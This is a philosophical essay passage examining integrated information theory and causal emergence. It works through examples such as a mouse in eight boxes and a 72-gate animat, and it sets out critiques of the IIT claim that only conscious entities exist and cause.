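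Suppose a mouse lives in a row of eight boxes. Every minute, a mouse in one of the first seven boxes ends up in one of those seven at random, possibly the same one. The eighth box is sealed, so a mouse in it stays there. If an experimenter puts the mouse in each box equally often, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight a minute later, so P(e) is always ⅛.

Putting the mouse in one of the seven connected boxes gives each of those seven a probability of 1/7, only slightly above ⅛. This amounts to log₂ (8/7), or about 0.19 bits. Putting it in the sealed box makes the outcome certain, which amounts to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The average over the eight boxes is (7 × 0.19 + 3) ÷ 8, or about 0.54 bits.

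We can now group the seven connected boxes and record only whether the mouse is in the group or in the sealed box. Each of these two states always leads to itself, so if both are equally likely, the effective information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The coarse description leaves out most of the detail, but its effective information is nearly twice as high because the random movements it ignores were the source of the uncertainty.

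Effective information and φs measure different things. Two unconnected gates that each copy their own value have 2 bits of effective information, as much as the loop of A and B, but their φs is zero. So even if effective information showed that large-scale causes are real, it would not show that integrated causes are real.

### Where the extra half-bit comes from

The example also shows what is most questionable about the measure. When the experimenter treats the eight boxes equally, the mouse starts in the sealed box one time in eight. When she treats the two groups equally, it starts there half the time. We can separate the effect of the grouping from the effect of this change by calculating all four combinations, dividing the remaining trials equally among the other seven boxes:

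| How often the mouse starts in the sealed box | Eight separate boxes | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Grouping the boxes makes no difference at all. The entire gain comes from putting the mouse in the sealed box more often.

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) describes a related objection from Aaronson, that the gain disappears if we weight states by how often they actually occur. The paper accepts this for the overall score, but argues that individual transitions can still score higher at the coarser scale. It also reports that the gain appears under every other condition tested, across a range of measures of causation, so the result does not depend on one formula. But these measures all show larger gains when the fine-grained system is noisier or more degenerate, so their agreement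 may only confirm that a coarse description can filter out noise.

Hoel answers the charge that the choice of starting states is arbitrary by comparing a system to a noisy communication channel, whose capacity is the most information it can carry if the sender chooses the signals well. Grouping states is like finding a good code. This explains why coarse descriptions are useful, but it also helps the critic. The eight boxes already have a capacity of 1 bit, which an experimenter can reach without grouping anything, as the table shows, so grouping states reveals this capacity but doesn't add to it.

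In a 2025 revision, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel treats the scales of a system as slices of a single object and calculates what each contributes to the system's causal workings, instead of looking for the one scale at which causation is strongest. Large and small causes would then both contribute, without one displacing the other. A reductionist can still ask whether a scale's calculated contribution means that it helps make anything happen.

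### An agent made of 72 gates

In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) make the most detailed case for large-scale causes. They took the best animat from the hardest block-catching task in the earlier evolution experiments and rebuilt it from 72 simple logic gates. Two gates are sensors, and the other 70 form five boxes of 10 to 17 gates each. Three of the boxes, A, B and C, affect one another. The other two are motors, which send nothing back.

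Every box has a single output gate, whose state counts as the state of the whole box. A signal takes four gate updates to pass through a box, so four small-scale updates make up one large-scale update. The agent moves exactly as it would if each box were a single unit.

The study used the Φ of IIT 3.0. Φ was 0.032 for the 43 gates inside A, B and C, and 0.213 for the same three boxes treated as single units. Albantakis and colleagues cut the same connection between gates in both calculations, so that they could not raise the score by hiding weak connections inside the boxes alone. At the small scale, the cut affected only the two gates it separated. Over four updates, its effects spread further and changed how A and C constrained B.

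Randomness can't explain this gain, because all the gates are deterministic. The objection about the mouse's starting box doesn't obviously apply either. Each box takes its state from one gate, so giving the box's two states equal weight doesn't favour unusual patterns of gates.

They then looked for the causes of a particular action. The agent moved left because its first motor was on and its second was off. The table gives the strength of the causes one update earlier at each scale.

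| What happened | Strength of its cause among gates (bits) | Strength of its cause among boxes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First motor on | 2.0 | 1.30 |
| Second motor off | 0.415 | 0.25 |
| Both together | none | 0.35 |

At the small scale, the two motor gates have no inputs in common, so their joint state has no cause beyond the separate causes of each gate's state, but at the large scale it has a cause of its own. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the gates are enough to predict the agent's movement, but only the boxes explain why it moved left, as opposed to why one motor was on and the other off.

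However, the individual motor states have stronger causes among the gates, so the large scale isn't stronger in every respect, even though it has a higher Φ and a joint cause. Each large-scale update also lasts as long as four gate updates, which gives an event time to influence both motors. One gate update is too short for that. Some of the difference between the scales may therefore come from looking further into the past, not from treating boxes as wholes.

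Even the joint cause is not the agent's integrated core. It consists of a sensor being off, A being off and C being on, so it includes a sensor from outside the core and omits B, which is in the core. Although A, B and C form an integrated whole, that whole does not cause the move to the left.

Albantakis and colleagues also traced the causes of the action back to the start of the trial, 31 gate updates earlier. Causal strength peaked every four updates, at the output gates of A, B and C. These gates matter because each receives the result of one box's computation and passes it to many gates in other boxes. The peaks are a good reason to describe the agent in terms of boxes. But a reductionist can accept them, because they occur at gates rather than at whole boxes.

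### Choosing the grain

If scores differ between scales, IIT needs a rule to decide which scale counts. Grasso and Albantakis show how many choices this involves in a small model of three interacting units, which could represent columns of neurons. Grouping two inputs into one raised the strength of one cause from 0.46 to 0.56. Doubling the time step raised the strength of another from 0 to 0.28, and then merging two of each unit's three states raised it further to 0.41.

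Under IIT, the right grain for a conscious system is the combination of units, time step and states that gives the highest φs. Tononi and colleagues suggest that the units in the human brain might be minicolumns, groups of roughly 100 to 1,000 neurons. In that case, neither single neurons nor larger regions could also count as units of the same system. They argue that counting more than one grain would multiply the substrate's causal power "for free". They accept that nobody could check every grain in practice.

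The designers of the agent made of gates, for example, chose its boxes themselves and could not rule out that a smaller set of gates or an intermediate grouping would have a higher Φ. IIT's later rule also requires each unit to be irreducible within itself. Signals inside boxes A, B and C run only from the inputs to the output, so these boxes apparently would not count as units. The theory's best worked example of an agent that is more integrated at a large scale would then no longer qualify.

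The strongest actual causes need not be large-scale, even in principle. Tononi and colleagues allow that they may sometimes lie at an intermediate grain and in several narrow processes, while a broader process is nearly as strong. They think the broader process can still reveal an important level of organisation, but this is a weaker claim than saying it is the cause.

Sánchez-Cañizares asks why the grain with the highest score should be privileged. Proponents answer with the principle that what actually exists is whatever exists the most, as measured by φs. The calculations are not evidence for this principle, because treating the highest score as decisive already assumes it.

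### What a higher score would have to prove

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst argued in 2021 that effective information supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, in which the coarser description tells us more but gives the system no extra causal power. In the mouse example, an experimenter can't put the mouse in "the connected boxes" without putting it in one of them, and its movements from that box account for everything that follows.

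Sánchez-Cañizares reaches a similar conclusion about integration. He thinks a reductionist can accept every value of Φ and still say that the basic units and their interactions produce it. To resist reductionism, he proposes supplementing IIT with nested hylomorphism, an Aristotelian view. According to this view, each level of organisation has a form, which selects one pattern of behaviour from those that the level below allows. The form is a cause in its own right, and integrated information is only a sign that the form is present.

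This would give the whole a causal role, but only if the parts leave the outcome open. In the loop of gates, whoever wired the gates selected the pattern, and the gates' rules then determine each step. Sánchez-Cañizares concedes that reductionism may be unassailable if the basic laws are deterministic. If they are not, he still needs evidence that forms, rather than chance, determine what the laws leave open.

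The measures don't show that small-scale causes are ever insufficient. Anyone who updates the 72 gates step by step will get every movement the agent makes. To conclude that the boxes caused a movement and the gates did not, we need the rule that an event's only cause is the candidate with the highest score. Kim's reductionist follows a different rule, on which a sufficient lower-level cause excludes any higher-level cause, so the gates would exclude the boxes. We can't choose between these rules by calculating α or φs. Anyone who uses the measures against Kim is therefore assuming that his form of exclusion fails.

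They do more against the charge that large-scale facts add nothing to an explanation. Someone who wants to know whether the mouse will ever leave only needs to know whether it is in the sealed box, and a list of its moves among the other seven boxes would obscure this. Facts about a group of neurons might explain a movement in the same way, by including only what matters.

But a large-scale cause of this kind is still a state of physical units, so the dispensability argument applies to it as much as to a state of single neurons.

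## Does it help to say that only conscious systems truly exist?

Anyone who says that a whole brain, and not its neurons, causes a movement needs a reason to discount the neurons. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi and colleagues offer a bold one. In their view, the neurons of a conscious person are not causes at all, because while she is conscious they do not exist in the sense that causing requires. The argument has five steps:

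1. Only a complex exists absolutely, meaning for itself and not just for an observer.
2. A unit's causal power can belong to only one such entity at a time.
3. So while a set of neurons forms a complex, the neurons do not also exist as entities of their own.
4. Only what exists absolutely can properly cause anything.
5. So the conscious person causes her actions, and her neurons do not.

Their summary is "I exist and cause—not my neurons".

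### Existing for oneself

The first step depends on distinguishing two kinds of existence. An experience exists for whoever has it, even if nobody else knows about it. A rock has causal power that people can observe, but there is nothing it is like to be a rock, so it exists only relative to a conscious observer. The 2022 version of the essay said that only conscious entities "truly" exist. The current version replaces "truly" with "absolutely" but still says that things like rocks "do not properly exist".

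This applies to the human body too. A body is much more integrated than a random assortment of organs, but some smaller set of units inside the skull presumably has a higher φs, so the body is not a complex. When a woman is in dreamless sleep, her heart keeps beating and a friend can watch her breathe, but according to Tononi and colleagues, in the absolute sense she is only an aggregate of much smaller entities.

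Tononi and colleagues call the second step the principle of no free existence. Suppose that neurons at the back of the cortex form a complex that supports an experience. If half of those neurons supported another experience, and the whole brain supported a third, the same causal power would be counted three times. The principle forbids this, and they derive it from three other principles: what actually exists is the candidate that exists the most, there must be a reason why an entity is this one and not another, and two entities that share all their properties are one entity.

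They liken the rule to conservation laws in physics. But nobody can measure a surplus of existence the way physicists can measure energy before and after a collision. It is also unclear that sharing units multiplies anything, since a footballer can belong to both a club and a national team and still be one person.

Under the theory, the neurons do not survive in the third step, either as tiny entities in their own right or as parts of the larger one. The rule excludes the tiny entities. Tononi and colleagues also reject the parts, because they regard a substrate as an "operational basis", which a researcher observes and manipulates to find out what powers there are. In their view, the experience exists in place of the neurons rather than resting on them.

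### Turning exclusion round

Tononi and colleagues think Kim's exclusion argument refutes the view, assumed by most neuroscientists, that neurons exist and decisions emerge from them as higher-level features. People who hold this view accept that decisions exist alongside neurons but are wary of saying that both cause the same movement, so decisions end up existing without any causal power.

IIT's proponents apply the ban earlier, to existence itself. Of the overlapping candidates, only the one with the highest φs exists absolutely, and in a conscious brain that is the one whose Φ-structure is the experience. The neurons can't compete with it as causes because they don't exist as separate entities. IIT's proponents conclude that "Decisions exclude micro causes", which is the reverse of Kim's view that small-scale causes exclude large-scale ones.

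The claim that only conscious systems truly exist fills a gap in the reply that pain is a Φ-structure. That reply left the firing of the neurons as a sufficient cause, distinct from the structure. If the neurons do not exist as such, there is no competing cause, and the theory's defenders don't have to add a force to physics or deny that physical effects have sufficient physical causes.

### Two raised hands and a computer

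Tononi and colleagues illustrate the view with a person who decides to raise her hand to ask a question. They expect a causal analysis to trace the movement back through her muscles, spinal cord and motor cortex to the neurons that support her experience of deciding. The process begins in a large complex, so they call the decision an intrinsic cause and the person an autonomous agent.

In the other case, she is in deep, unconscious sleep when a burst of activity in her spinal cord lifts her hand. Tracing the movement's causes now leads back to many tiny complexes, with no large one that the movement could belong to. Tononi and colleagues call this cause extrinsic and expect it to be comparatively weak.

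In integrated information theory, a rock that rolls downhill into an empty car is also an extrinsic cause, since neither the rock nor the car exists for itself. Some proponents of the theory describe the crash as "dust causing dust". They don't object to people saying that the rock caused the crash, but they think this describes a connection between things that exist only relative to an observer.

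They say the same of computers. The 117-gate computer splits into many small complexes, so it does not exist for itself as a whole. They conclude that it cannot genuinely cause anything or be responsible for anything, however intelligently it acts, and they think this has important legal implications for how people build and operate computers. On this view, no single agent acts when the duplicate of the woman at the radiator pulls its hand away.

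This verdict depends on the rule that a system can be conscious at only one grain. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on the same rule, and that one could in principle apply IIT to units other than hardware components. If a system could be conscious at more than one grain, the simulated brain might exist and cause things alongside the dust.

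### What the neurons still explain

A researcher would have to calculate the person's Φ-structure from her neurons, whose rules and present state completely determine it. Tononi and colleagues also accept that a fast computer with an accurate model of her neurons could predict which charity she will choose. It could take what they call a "shortcut" and update each simulated neuron from its inputs, without calculating φs or any Φ-structure.

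They reply that a researcher can infer an experience from neurons without the neurons determining it, just as someone could work out a dog's size from its shadow although the shadow doesn't produce the dog. As for the computer's forecast, they say that predicting an action is not the same as causing it.

The comparison of neurons to a dog's shadow fails in one respect. Changing the shadow doesn't change the dog, but an anaesthetic that acts on neurons takes away the experience. Proponents could say that the drug acts on the conscious entity itself, which an observer describes as a set of neurons. That reply is consistent, but it implies that the word "neurons" refers to something real.

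If "dust causing dust" accounts for everything a computer does, it is hard to see why the same kind of account should fail for a brain, since the neuron-by-neuron account leaves nothing the brain does unexplained. Proponents would answer that the computer's tiny complexes exist separately, while in a conscious brain a larger entity exists instead of the individual neurons. But this claim about what exists doesn't identify any event that the neurons fail to cause.

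The loop of two gates and its recoded version show that, on this view, what truly exists in a circuit has little to do with how the circuit behaves. The original pair makes its lamp blink as a single entity, while in the recoded version the blinking is caused by at most two specks of dust, one for each gate. Yet the lamps always match, and in each circuit the gates' rules account for every blink. Anyone who accepts those rules as a complete causal explanation of the recoded circuit needs a reason to reject the same kind of explanation for the original. The only reason IIT's proponents give is that the original has a higher φs, which they take to determine what exists.

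### Is the power shown or assumed?

The principle that only what exists can cause anything sounds undeniable in the everyday sense of "exists", in which unicorns don't exist but rocks and neurons do. The argument, however, depends on a special sense in which only conscious entities exist. In that sense the principle is far from obvious, because a rock that doesn't exist for itself can still dent a car.

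The raised hand and the muscles that lift it are parts of a body, which exists only relatively. If things that exist only relatively can undergo an effect, as the hand does, and pass one on, as the muscles do, then neurons should be able to cause one. If they can't, the person's decision hasn't really raised a hand.

Tononi and colleagues favour the special sense of "exist" mainly because each of us knows immediately that our own experience exists, while we only infer everything else. But how certain we are of something doesn't measure how fully it exists. A sailor may be surer that he is seasick than that there is a reef nearby, but the reef can still sink his ship. They also quote the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who compared a world without consciousness to "a play before empty benches". Without an audience, nobody knows what the actors are doing, but the actors can still affect one another.

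Yurchenko (2024) argues in *Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist* that IIT's account of free will is circular, or else merely postulates what it is meant to prove, because it starts by assuming that consciousness has causal power. He thinks it does so by conflating the existence Descartes was certain of when he reflected on his own thinking with the physical existence that goes with causal power. Sanfey (2024) objects in *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* that IIT's proponents infer the causal power of consciousness from its existence, which reverses Plato's principle of inferring that something exists from its causal power.

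The charge of circularity is partly fair. A theory may start from a definition and be accepted later because of what it explains, and Tononi and colleagues say that their conclusions about free will matter only if IIT first survives conceptual and empirical tests. But then the claim that consciousness has causal power depends on accepting IIT, so it can't also be a reason to accept the theory.

They do propose experiments that bear on free will directly. A volunteer's hand would move in one of four ways:

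- by reflex, after a tap on a tendon
- because of a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex
- voluntarily, when the volunteer feels an urge to move it
- voluntarily, after the volunteer has considered which charity should receive a donation

They predict that the causal process will begin outside the main complex in the first two cases and inside it in the others, and that the cause will be stronger after deliberation than after an urge.

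These experiments could refute the claim that voluntary actions begin in the main complex. They couldn't show that the neurons there are not causes, because someone who thinks neurons alone cause our actions would also expect a reflex and a considered choice to begin in different places. The calculation itself connects one pattern of neural activity with the next. Proponents have to add their view of what exists to get from "this pattern caused that one" to "I caused it, and my neurons did not".

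The calculation also might not pick out the conscious whole. For the agent made of 72 gates, the cause of the leftward move included a sensor outside the integrated core and only part of the core itself.

### One kind of thing or two?

Yurchenko also accuses Tononi and colleagues of dualism. They write of a "great divide of being" between what exists absolutely and what exists only for something else, and he takes this to split reality into mind and matter. He thinks their account of free will needs two assumptions. One is that large-scale events can act on the small-scale events beneath them, which would give the same movement two causes. The other is that information has causal power beyond that of matter.

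Yurchenko suggests that this picture, also found in everyday psychology, is attractive because it is simple. He also grants that someone who knows a person's habits can sometimes predict that person's behavior more accurately than a model of their neurons could. He accepts this way of describing people as a method, but he thinks IIT's proponents mistake a useful description for a fact about what exists.

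Tononi and colleagues answer that their view "leaves no room for emergence or dualisms of any sort". Downward causation requires two levels, and they recognise only one. When the woman raises her hand to ask a question, the complex acts on neurons outside it, so the influence runs from one place to another, not from a higher level to a lower one. This is a good answer to the charge of double causation, provided that the neurons inside the complex have no separate existence.

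Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2023), in *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0’s Realist Idealism*, also read the theory as recognising only one kind of thing, experiences. They distinguish two ways of removing something from a list of what exists. Scientists may find that it is the same as something else on the list, as genes turned out to be DNA, or that it never existed, as with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released. On this reading of the theory, a complex and its Φ-structure are like genes, since both turn out to be an experience described from outside, while unconscious things, such as rocks and bodies, are like phlogiston.

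If "a complex of neurons" and "an experience" describe the same thing, though, the neurons acting together cause whatever the experience causes, just as DNA does whatever genes do. "Not my neurons" would then be true only of individual neurons. The reductionist whom Sánchez-Cañizares describes could accept much of this, because he counts the basic units together with all their interactions. To keep the contrast between a person and her neurons, proponents have to treat the neurons less like DNA and more like phlogiston, which doesn't exist.

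Cea and colleagues find another difficulty in the starting assumptions of IIT. The theory's proponents are realists, in that they assume something exists independently of our experience. Yet if only experiences exist, nothing seems to exist independently of experience. Cea and colleagues consider three ways out and reject them all:

- Realism might be only a working guideline for research. But the guideline still tells researchers to suppose that there is a world outside the mind.
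- Rocks might exist in the relative sense. But realism requires them to exist independently of minds, and relative existence depends on an observer.
- Rocks might have a hidden nature that nobody can know. But IIT's proponents claim to know that rocks have no existence of their own.

The proposed solution is that only other experiences exist independently of one person's experience. This removes the contradiction without changing the theory's core assumptions, but it makes the physical world unfamiliar, since the radiator that hurts the woman's palm would be at most a collection of tiny experiences.

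### Minds made from parts that do not exist

In *Only consciousness truly exists?*, Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2024) test the theory on a system of three units. Two units, A and B, form a complex with a φs of 0.32. The third unit, C, is also connected to A, but the pair A and C has a φs of only 0.28, so it does not exist absolutely, and neither does C by itself. Cea and colleagues then turn C on and connect it to itself. The φs of A and C rises to 0.30, while that of A and B falls to 0.29. A and B therefore stop being a conscious entity, although Cea and colleagues changed neither unit nor the connections between them.

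This is harder to explain away than the effect of an anaesthetic, because proponents can say that the drug acts on the conscious entity itself, whereas C was never part of the entity that vanished. If C existed only for an observer, it is mysterious how changing C could end something that existed absolutely.

The same paper describes an engineer who mounts three logic gates on a circuit board, joins them with wires and connects a five-volt supply. If they start in the right state, the gates form a complex with a φs of 0.42. According to IIT, the engineer has made something that exists for itself, apparently from parts that existed only for her.

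Proponents might call this dependence merely operational, a matter of how researchers manipulate and measure things. But those manipulations determine whether a conscious entity exists, so Cea and colleagues conclude that operations and existence can't be separated so sharply.

A better reply is that a wire may not exist absolutely as a whole, but may consist of tiny complexes, or "dust", that do. Cea and colleagues object that the smallest of these would have no parts, and that calculating φs requires dividing a system into at least two. Tononi and colleagues, by contrast, require even the smallest units to have power over themselves and some indeterminism of their own. To defend this reply, they would have to explain how a unit without parts can be integrated. They would also have to accept that the smallest constituents of a wire have some minimal experience.

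Cea and colleagues suggest giving at least some unconscious things an existence of their own. Proponents could do this and still deny that the neurons of a complex can be counted twice, so a conscious person would still exist in place of her neurons. But rocks and computers might then exist without being conscious, and the principle that only what exists can cause would not rule them out as causes. If a computer could be a cause without existing for itself, proponents would need some other reason to deny that neurons could be causes too.
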